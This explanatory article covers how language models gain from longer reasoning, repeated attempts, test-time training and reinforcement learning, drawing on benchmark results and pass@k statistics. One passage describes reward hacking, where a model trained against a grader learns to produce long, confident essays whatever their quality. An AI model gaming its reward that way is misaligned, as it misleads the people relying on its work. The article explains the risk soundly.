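# Inference-time scaling, test-time training and the limits of reward-driven improvement in AI

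## What are inference-time scaling, test-time training and reward-driven improvement?

Inference-time scaling, test-time training and reinforcement learning are ways to get better results from an AI language model after its main training. Inference-time scaling gives the model more computation on each task, so that it can write longer reasoning or make more attempts. Test-time training changes the model itself, using data derived from the problem it has to solve. Reinforcement learning trains the model further, usually in advance and on many problems, using a score for each attempt to guide how the model changes. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning became central to AI development in September 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 model.

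### Tokens, weights and compute

Language models work on text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. A model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities also depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its network. Large models have many billions of weights.

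Pre-training gives the weights their first useful values. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue any text. Any changes the developer makes to the weights after that are called post-training. Inference is running the trained model on a task.

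Training and inference both use up compute, which engineers count in FLOP, or floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Kaplan and colleagues give a handy rule. A model with N weights needs about 2N operations for each token it processes at inference, and about 6N for each token it trains on, because training also has to work backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change. Take an imaginary model with 100 billion weights. Pre-training it on ten trillion tokens costs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning costs about 2 × 10¹⁵. The developer could serve three billion such answers before inference had used as much compute as pre-training did. (Real frontier runs are bigger: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest at probably over 10²⁶ FLOP, and the computing bill for a frontier run at around $500 million.)

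The 2N rule leaves out a term that grows with the length of the preceding text, so it somewhat underestimates the compute needed for very long reasoning.

### Scaling laws and how to read a logarithmic axis

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to the compute, data or number of attempts used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the basic form as

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

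Here C is the compute, the size of the model or the amount of training data. L is the loss, a measure of how little probability the model gave to the tokens that came next, so lower is better. L∞ is a floor that the loss never gets below, however large C is. A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls toward that floor as C grows. The formula describes measurements over some range, and nobody has proved that it must hold outside that range. The range can be very wide, though. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) recounts that loss falls in this predictable way over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of model size, data and compute.

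The exponent α is small. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without the floor and found an exponent of about 0.050 for compute. At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that readers easily miss this because the published graphs have logarithmic axes stretched to fit the page.

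Each step along a logarithmic axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, say from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000, instead of adding the same amount. Suppose that a model's accuracy on some test forms a straight line when plotted against compute on such an axis, rising ten percentage points per step. Going from 40% to 70% then takes a thousand times the compute. If the model uses 1 unit of compute at 40%, the first ten-point gain takes 9 more units, the next takes 90, and the last takes 900. The straight line is encouraging because the gains continue and one can plan for them, but it also shows steeply diminishing returns, and it must eventually bend because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

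The scaling curve alone doesn't determine whether the extra resources are worthwhile. Forethought acknowledges that a model's practical value may grow much faster than its test scores, in which case a thousandfold increase in resources could still be justified.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a problem, each a complete try from prompt to answer. Each attempt receives a numerical reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more probable and lower-scoring ones less so, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. This requires no example solutions for the model to imitate, but it does require a verifier, which is anything that judges whether an attempt is correct or how good it is, such as a unit test for code,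 a proof checker or another model. A task is checkable if a program can score attempts reliably and with little computation. The standard examples are mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests.

### One problem, four places to spend

A mathematics competition might ask how many ways there are to colour the twelve edges of a cube with three colours so that no face has all four edges the same colour. The answer is a single whole number. Suppose a model has to find it by reasoning in text, without running code. A developer or user who wants a better chance of getting the right number can add compute in four places.

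**Longer reasoning** gives the model room to consider more cases and check its work. Before it answers, the model writes a chain of thought in which it counts all the colourings, subtracts those with a one-coloured face, notices that neighbouring faces share an edge, and corrects for the overlap. A response twice as long takes twice the compute, according to Raschka (2025), a writer on machine learning. All the extra tokens go into a single line of reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that recovery from an early misconception therefore depends on the model revising itself along that line. If it forgets the shared edges at the start, it has to correct the omission later in the same chain of thought.

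The model can also solve the problem from scratch many times. A hundred attempts use a hundred times as much compute as one, but they are independent and can run in parallel, so the user need not wait longer. Researchers measure the benefit with coverage, also written pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A person or program must still choose one of the answers, by majority vote or with a verifier. Some hybrid systems score unfinished attempts and drop the weak ones early, and others have the model improve the best finished candidates. All of these methods are fixed-weight search as long as the model's weights don't change.

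Test-time training updates the model's weights for the problem at hand. For the cube problem, the model might first practise on related problems, such as the edges of a square or a triangular prism, where the counts are small enough to check. An algorithm adjusts the weights based on that practice, and the adjusted model then tackles the cube. The weights can also be updated after failed attempts. Raschka describes a method from the 2025 paper *Learning to Reason from Feedback at Test-Time* in which a small trainable component does this after each failure, so the prompt doesn't have to keep growing to hold what was learned. By the rule of thumb above, training on a token takes about three times as much compute as processing it at inference, and producing the practice data takes additional compute. Because the weight changes are specific to one problem, the next problem requires new training.

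Months earlier, the developer could have used **reinforcement learning** by collecting a hundred thousand counting problems with known answers, letting the model make many attempts at each, and rewarding the correct ones. None of those problems would need to involve this cube. The developer would hope that habits that led to correct answers in training, such as checking for overlaps, carry over to the cube problem.

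The table shows the gaps between these options for the imaginary model with 100 billion weights. The amounts are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Where the compute goes | Assumed amount | Approximate FLOP | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 10,000 tokens | 2 × 10¹⁵ | User, on every use |
| Longer reasoning | 100,000 tokens | 2 × 10¹⁶ | User, on every use |
| More attempts | 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens | 2 × 10¹⁷ | User, on every use |
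| Weight updates on this problem | 1,000 practice attempts of 10,000 tokens, written and then trained on | 8 × 10¹⁸ | User, on every new problem |
| Reinforcement learning beforehand | 100,000 problems, 100 attempts each, 10,000 tokens per attempt | 8 × 10²² | Developer, once |

("User" here covers whoever foots the bill for running the model, which may be a company that offers the service at a loss.)

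Reinforcement learning takes a large amount of compute in this table, but only once, during training. Spread over a billion answers, it adds about 4% to the compute for each one. Making a hundred attempts per question multiplies the compute for every question by a hundred. Whether compute is used once in training or again for each question matters more for the economics than any single figure.

An advantage of paying per use is that the money can go to the tasks where it helps. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of spending 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simpler, more intuitive task. A tenfold larger pre-training run, by contrast, raises the cost of every task. Paying per use also leads to the drawbacks Ord describes. Users with more money get a more capable system, and if each task takes a hundred times the inference compute,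 the same stock of chips can work on only a hundredth as many tasks at once.

The one-off cost of training and the cost of each use are linked, because reinforcement learning tends to produce models that write longer chains of thought, which makes every later answer more expensive.

### The turn to reasoning models

Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by pre-training bigger ones on more text. Asking a model to reason step by step was already common, and a 2022 paper had shown that the instruction alone raised accuracy. The change of direction is usually dated to 12 September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1, a model the company had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought productively.

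The AIME, a fifteen-problem American exam for very strong school students, was the test that drew the most attention. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, and 83% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used. OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking, with compute plotted on a logarithmic scale.

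Other developers quickly followed, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since then have come increasingly from post-training and from using more compute when the model runs, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pre-training.

### Two claims

People have drawn two strong conclusions from this turn, one hopeful and one restrictive.

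The hopeful claim, slightly older than o1, is that long response times and many attempts can extend scaling laws by several more orders of magnitude of compute. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes a June 2024 passage in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asked what a model might do if it could use millions of tokens. *o1* (2024), a reference page on the model, records that on the day of its release Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that o1 thought for only seconds, and that the company wanted its successors to think for hours, days or "even weeks". He conceded that inference would cost more, but asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug.

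Inference can certainly use far more compute. Lengthening the reasoning from ten thousand tokens to ten million and making a thousand attempts would multiply the compute by a million, or six orders of magnitude. But the claim also requires performance to keep improving across that whole range, and the last increases in compute to be worth their price to somebody. The word "scaling" implies neither. Hariri and colleagues use it only for how performance varies with the budget, and they stress that for some methods a bigger budget brings worse results.

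The restrictive claim is that reinforcement learning helps only where a reward can be collected. Read narrowly, this is close to true by definition, because an algorithm that learns by moving towards better-scoring attempts needs scores. People argue about the wider reading, which is that models will improve fast at mathematics and programming but much more slowly at work that no program can check, such as writing a good essay or giving sound strategic advice. Early evidence tended to support this. When OpenAI had human raters compare answers to open-ended prompts, they preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some natural-language tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on research published before December 2025, found that most evidence on the effect of reasoning techniques still came from mathematics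 and programming. The scarcity of evidence from other fields could mean that the techniques fail there, or just that few people had measured them.

The wider reading would be wrong if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other tasks, or if developers could build usable rewards for essays and advice, for instance by having another model grade them. Such substitutes risk reward hacking, where training raises the measured reward without producing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, if the grading model favors long, confident essays, training will produce long, confident essays, whether or not they are good.

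The hopeful claim also faces this difficulty. Making a hundred attempts at the cube problem is worth a hundred times the compute only if there is a way to identify the correct answer among them.

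## What does a model gain by thinking longer?

A longer chain of thought lets a language model do extra computation in sequence, so each step can use the result of the one before. In the cube problem, counting all the colourings, subtracting those with a one-coloured face and correcting for the overlaps gives 531,441 − 118,098 + 10,935 − 972 + 117 − 18 + 3 = 423,408. Writing down each number as it goes lets the model do a little counting at a time, instead of having to work out all seven numbers and their total before it writes the first digit of the answer.

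### Serial steps

Modern language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers, often several dozen and sometimes more than a hundred. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, and each position can draw on every earlier one, but the layers run one after another. The network can therefore do a huge amount of parallel work for each new token, but the number of layers limits how many steps it can do in a row. Writing a token gets around this limit, because the new token goes into the first layer and the whole stack runs again.

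*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) makes this precise using circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. The depth of a circuit of logic gates is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. The circuit depth of a function is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes it. Adding gates side by side doesn't increase the depth, so the measure captures how much of a computation has to happen in order.

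TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates whose depth stays fixed as the input grows and whose number of gates grows only polynomially. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that the class is broad enough to include multiplication, division and sorting. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. With a long enough chain, transformers can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and with an unlimited chain they can simulate any computer program. In the proofs, the written tokens record the state and memory of the simulated machine, and each pass through the transformer's layers carries out one step.

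A model can track the order of five cups through a long list of swaps by writing out the new order after each swap, because each step is trivial. Without writing out steps, no fixed stack of layers can find the final order for lists of every length if the complexity class TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up, as most theorists believe but nobody has proved. *Let Me Think!* (2025) makes a similar argument about deciding whether two points in a network are connected, and concludes that one long chain of thought can be worth exponentially many short ones.

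These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so we can infer less from them about any particular model. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, covering a billion swaps in thirty rounds, though training may not find this shortcut. For some problems, called P-complete, theorists doubt that any such shortcut exists. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that a chain of thought helped only on the benchmarks it classed as P-complete and not on those it placed in TC⁰. The theory predicts this pattern, although sorting everyday benchmarks into these classes takes some judgment.

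A written chain also lets a model check its work. A transformer can't delete a token after writing it, but it can write that the last step counted a shared edge twice, and everything it writes afterwards will depend on that correction. It can also test its method on a smaller case. A single square, for example, has 81 colourings, of which 3 use only one colour, leaving 78, which is easy to confirm by hand.

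### Why long chains had to be learned

Room to write is not enough to make a base model catch and correct its own errors. The published solutions in its training data mostly leave out the false starts, so it has seen relatively few examples of someone noticing an error halfway through and recovering. If it has to keep going for thousands more tokens, it tends to repeat itself or elaborate on a wrong answer.

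In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the final answer, so a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it scores as well as one that made no mistake. Training then makes checking and backtracking more likely. Both add text, so the chains of thought get longer as a side effect.

Budget forcing, a technique from early 2025, helps separate the effect of length from that of learned skill because it changes the length of the reasoning directly. Its inventors demonstrated it on s1-32B, a model that had learned to reason by imitating the output of a stronger reasoning model. To shorten the reasoning, the software cuts it off at a maximum length and makes the model answer. To lengthen it, the software appends the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop, and the model carries on. Accuracy on competition mathematics and science questions rose with average thinking time, in a curve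 that looked much like o1's.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that most of this rise came from the left side of the curve, where cutting a model's reasoning short had lowered its scores. That harm doesn't show that extra thinking would help, and appending "Wait" to prolong the reasoning added comparatively little on the right. Wu contrasts this with models such as DeepSeek-R1, which learned during reinforcement learning to write longer chains and thereby exceeded their earlier best scores. The comparison suggests that o1's curve depended on a trained ability to use the extra tokens, not just on having them.

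### The slope in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI published charts of o1's AIME accuracy against training compute and test-time compute, but left the numbers off the compute axes. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord infers from the spacing that test-time compute increases by almost exactly a factor of 100 across the chart, while accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80%. That is a gain of 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, or about 9 points per doubling.

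Ord found almost the same slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on another version of the AIME, and a similar one for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract grid puzzles. He calls the climb from 20% to 80% common but not universal, since some combinations of model, method and benchmark level off below 80% or rise more slowly. The straight line is presumably the middle of an S-shaped curve, so we can't extrapolate far from its slope in either direction.

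In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord worked out how much of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement from base model to reasoning model came from longer chains of thought. Using benchmark data from the research organisation Epoch AI, he drew a trend line through the reasoning model's scores at different lengths and measured how far below it the base model fell. This gap at equal length is what reinforcement learning added without any extra tokens. The rest of the improvement, along the line, came with longer chains.

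| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer chains (points) | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice AIME exams) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest chains were about 30 times as long as the base model's. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier compared the base model with the reasoning model when its thinking mode was off, and credited about half of the gain to training and half to length. But even with thinking off, the reasoning model wrote about twice as much as the base model, so some of the gain they credited to training came from length.

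Ord's calculation covers one pair of models from one company, and he had to assume that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the base. If Anthropic started from something better, the true gain at equal length would be even smaller. A bigger problem is that people can misread the table. The base model couldn't have gained the other 28 points on MATH by writing 30 times as much, so the 6 points gained at equal length shouldn't be taken as reinforcement learning's whole contribution. Ord agrees, and says that training mainly made the long chains usable. The table is better read as showing that most of the improvement depends on extra tokens, which somebody has to pay for on every use.

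### Curves from 2026

The o1 chart covered a model answering exam questions in a single chain of thought. By 2026, the harder benchmarks had models running commands, editing files and responding to the results, over runs of millions of tokens. The most careful measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with compute budgets well above the usual range. The table shows the average gain from exceeding that range.

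| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
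| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Average scores rise by about 12 points on FrontierMath with a tenfold increase in budget, and by about 6 points per tenfold increase on Humanity's Last Exam. Both gains are well below o1's gain of 30 points, though these tests are harder and the budgets start higher. The gains also vary widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

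The two software rows understate the benefit of a larger token budget because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and hundreds of times more compute added almost nothing.

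These curves reflect more than longer thinking. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and a task counted as solved if any of them was right. In half of the runs, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. A run of ten million tokens also contains far less than ten million tokens of new reasoning, because the count includes everything the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads much of its history at every step.

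AISI offers an explanation of why such curves can rise smoothly over such a wide range. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any model used to solve a task grew with the time a skilled person would need. By AISI's rough figures, a one-minute job takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long job takes millions and a week's work takes billions. A benchmark contains tasks of many lengths, so each increase in budget lets models solve more of them. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The relationship has a lot of scatter, and AISI has tested it only in software and cybersecurity.

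On this account, a small budget mostly cuts off the longest tasks, which lowers a better model's results more. Measurements support this. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues levelled off early as the budget grew, while later models generally kept improving. In cybersecurity, AISI estimated the length of task, in human time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. In separate cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of tokens added about the same number of points to the success rate, as with o1, and that models varied in how well they used a large budget.

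### Working past the context window

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. The smallest window in the study by McFadyen and colleagues held 200,000 tokens, so a run of several million tokens fits only if earlier text is discarded or compressed. They used compaction, in which the model replaced the earlier part of the running text with a summary once the text passed 130,000 tokens.

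The choice of method can matter more than the amount of thinking. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. A harness is the software that runs the games, shows the model each new screen and decides how much history it can see. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the benchmark. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest history once the total passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and compacting older history instead of dropping it raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

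OpenAI has an interest in that result, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later tested a newer model both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. On games the model solved with both harnesses at the same effort setting, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

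GPT-6 Astra has six settings for reasoning effort, and their effect depended heavily on the harness. On the Standard harness, the score fell from 35.2% at "none" to 17.5% at "low", then rose through 38.6%, 54.8% and 59.3% to 62.7% at "max". On the adapter, every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter run at "none" beat the Standard run at "max" by 34 points. Much of the extra thinking on the Standard harness seems to have gone into rebuilding what the model had already worked out. Because the adapter scores are so close to 100%, they can't show how much effort would matter on harder games.

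ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare models fairly, since it gives every company's model the same bare interface. It keeps the adapter to show what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. A comparison that circulated widely in September, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, used scores from different harnesses. Effort settings are only a loose guide to compute. On the Standard harness, Astra's "max" run was the cheapest of the six.

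### Where longer thinking levels off or hurts

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that a model's scores typically level off as its thinking time increases. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, by running code or testing an exploit, and much less where feedback is weak or absent. That would explain the result on HealthBench, which has no tests to run and no environment that responds to the model's actions.

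Thinking longer sometimes makes a model less accurate. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to provoke this. In one, models had to say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but the prompt also included up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but 85–90% right with long reasoning. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

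The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled runs, they asked for a particular amount of reasoning. In the natural runs, they let the model decide, collected five responses to each question and ranked them by length. The largest fall, from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek-R1 with five distracting statements, appeared in the natural runs but not in the controlled ones. A response that has gone wrong is likely to run long, so part of that fall may come from confusion causing length, not the reverse. The decline in Claude Opus 4 is harder to explain this way because it appeared in both kinds of run.

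But the effect varied by model and task. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable on the fruit questions, and it improved with longer reasoning in the controlled runs that used snippets of Python code as the distraction. None of the models lost accuracy with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The reasoning text gives some idea of what goes wrong. Models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, and on logic puzzles the longest responses tended to test every possibility and second-guess sound deductions. When a trivial question resembled a famous paradox, models applied the paradox's solution to it.

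Researchers at Apple made the more sweeping claim that there is a fundamental limit to what current reasoning models can gain from extra thinking (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). *The Illusion of Thinking* tested models on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. On easy puzzles, models without long reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. At medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. Beyond some point, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were mostly far below their token limit (64,000 for the Claude and DeepSeek models). Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

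*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, attributed the models' failures to the tests. It argued that the models had reached limits on output length, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that a puzzle with a long answer isn't necessarily hard. These objections have some merit, since a fifteen-disc tower would need over 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. One would also expect a sudden collapse if models made errors at a small, constant rate. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time completes the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, on 73% of attempts. With eight discs and 255 moves it succeeds 8% of the time, and with ten discs almost never.

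But the reply doesn't account for all of the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to fail at eight discs, where the full answer fits easily within the limit. It got past move 100 with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, which a constant rate of error per move wouldn't produce. It also failed a river-crossing puzzle that has an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that such puzzles were rare in its training data, which seems plausible. If so, the collapse reflects what these models had learned by early 2025, which is a weaker claim than a limit on reasoning itself.

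Newer models' answers still sometimes get worse as they keep thinking. On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues found that models from 2025 and 2026 would reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one. On long puzzles, though, newer models do much better. With the adapter harness at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote its own programs to search a maze and predict where the guards would go. The reply to Apple had asked for something close to this, a test that separates understanding a procedure from typing it out. But these puzzles differ from Apple's, so the results don't show whether Astra could correctly write out a thousand Tower of Hanoi moves without running code.

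## What does a model gain from many attempts?

Repeated attempts at a problem are useful because a language model can answer differently each time. The software draws each token at random, using the model's probabilities. Unlike a later step in a chain of thought, a fresh attempt can't build on earlier work, but it also doesn't carry over earlier mistakes.

### The chance of at least one success

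Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a probability p = 0.001 of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. The chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, since each further 1,000 attempts multiply it by about 0.37. For any small p, a 63% chance of success takes about 1/p attempts, which is about a million for a problem that the model solves once in a million tries.

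Coverage on a benchmark is the average of pass@k over its problems. Nobody knows the true p for each problem, so researchers make n attempts at each and count the correct ones, c. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives too low a figure on average, because underestimating p raises the estimated failure rate by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

The usual remedy comes from Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021):

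$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of groups of k attempts, drawn from the n, that contain no correct attempt. With ten attempts, two of them correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no correct attempt. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 53%, whereas the obvious method gives 49%.

This estimator is unbiased, so its errors average out over many repetitions, but a single estimate can still be far off. A problem with p = 0.001 yields no successes in 1,000 attempts about 37% of the time, and the estimate is then zero for every k. The formula also works only when k is no larger than n, so it can't estimate the chance of at least one success in more attempts than the model has already made.

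### Ten thousand attempts

The experiment that made coverage curves well known dates from 2024. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, named their paper after the monkeys who would eventually type out any given text by hitting keys at random. They used five tasks:

- GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems in mathematics
- MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems
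- MiniF2F-MATH, mathematics problems that call for a formal proof in Lean, a language whose software checks every step
- CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems
- SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues from GitHub

On the first four tasks, they made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 to 140 problems per task. On SWE-bench Lite they stopped at 250 attempts per problem, because each one was a full session of searching and editing code. Every attempt at a problem used the same prompt and ran separately from the others.

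| Task | Model | Attempts | Coverage with one attempt | Coverage with all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 250 | 15.9% | 56% |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% |
| CodeContests | All eight Pythia models | 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

The SWE-bench result drew attention because the best single-attempt system of the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43% of the problems. The result relied on the benchmark's own tests to identify working fixes, and coverage is much less useful to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. About 11% of the problems had tests that could both pass and fail the same code, but Brown and colleagues saw a similar trend after they removed those problems. On CodeContests, some tests rejected correct programs, so the true coverage may be higher than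 measured.

The Pythia rows are harder to interpret because an attempt on MATH counts as correct if its final answer matches the official one, however the model got there. When the answer is a small whole number, a model may well hit it by luck in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues checked for this by reading 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them. That is reassuring about Llama, but it doesn't show how Pythia-160M, a model with a fiftieth as many weights, reached 57%. It is much harder to pass a hidden set of program tests by luck, and the Pythia models scored zero on those. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training, which may well be true too.

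The official answer to one GSM8K problem was wrong. It gave an average loss as $3 when the correct figure was $3.50. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never answered $3 in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only problem in the GSM8K sample that it failed. The smaller 8B model sometimes answered $3 and was marked correct.

Extra attempts can sometimes replace a bigger model. The 8B model can make roughly nine attempts with the compute the 70B model uses for one. At equal compute, the 8B model had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and the Lean proofs, but the 70B model almost always did better on CodeContests. The smaller model does better only where its chance of success per attempt is not too far below the larger model's.

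Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula described most of their curves, with c now standing for coverage:

$$\log c \approx a\,k^{b}$$

Both a and b are negative, so as k grows, log c rises towards zero and coverage towards 100%. The curve is close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis over much of its range. The fit was looser than for pre-training scaling laws, and it was poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Lean proofs.

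### Why the average follows a power law

This formula is puzzling because it implies much slower improvement than on any single problem, where the failure rate falls exponentially with k. When coverage is high, −log c is almost equal to the share of problems still unsolved, so under the formula that share falls only as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed both patterns in the same data, from Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. Individual problems followed the exponential curve and the average followed the power law.

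One proposed explanation is that the problems differ enormously in difficulty. The model soon solves those with a reasonable success rate per attempt, and further gains in the average then depend on those with success rates close to zero. As the number of attempts, k, grows, the model solves harder and harder problems. For each problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with k, but it falls more slowly for harder problems.

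To make this exact, let f(p) be the density of success rates across the benchmark, which describes how thickly the problems cluster around each value of p. Coverage is then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp$$

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if f(p) behaves like C·pᵇ⁻¹ near zero, for some positive constants C and b, then for large k

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

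(They put the minus sign in the exponent, so their b is positive. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions and here only contributes a constant.) They also prove the converse. Under mild conditions, a benchmark that follows a power law with exponent b must have a density close to a multiple of pᵇ⁻¹ near zero.

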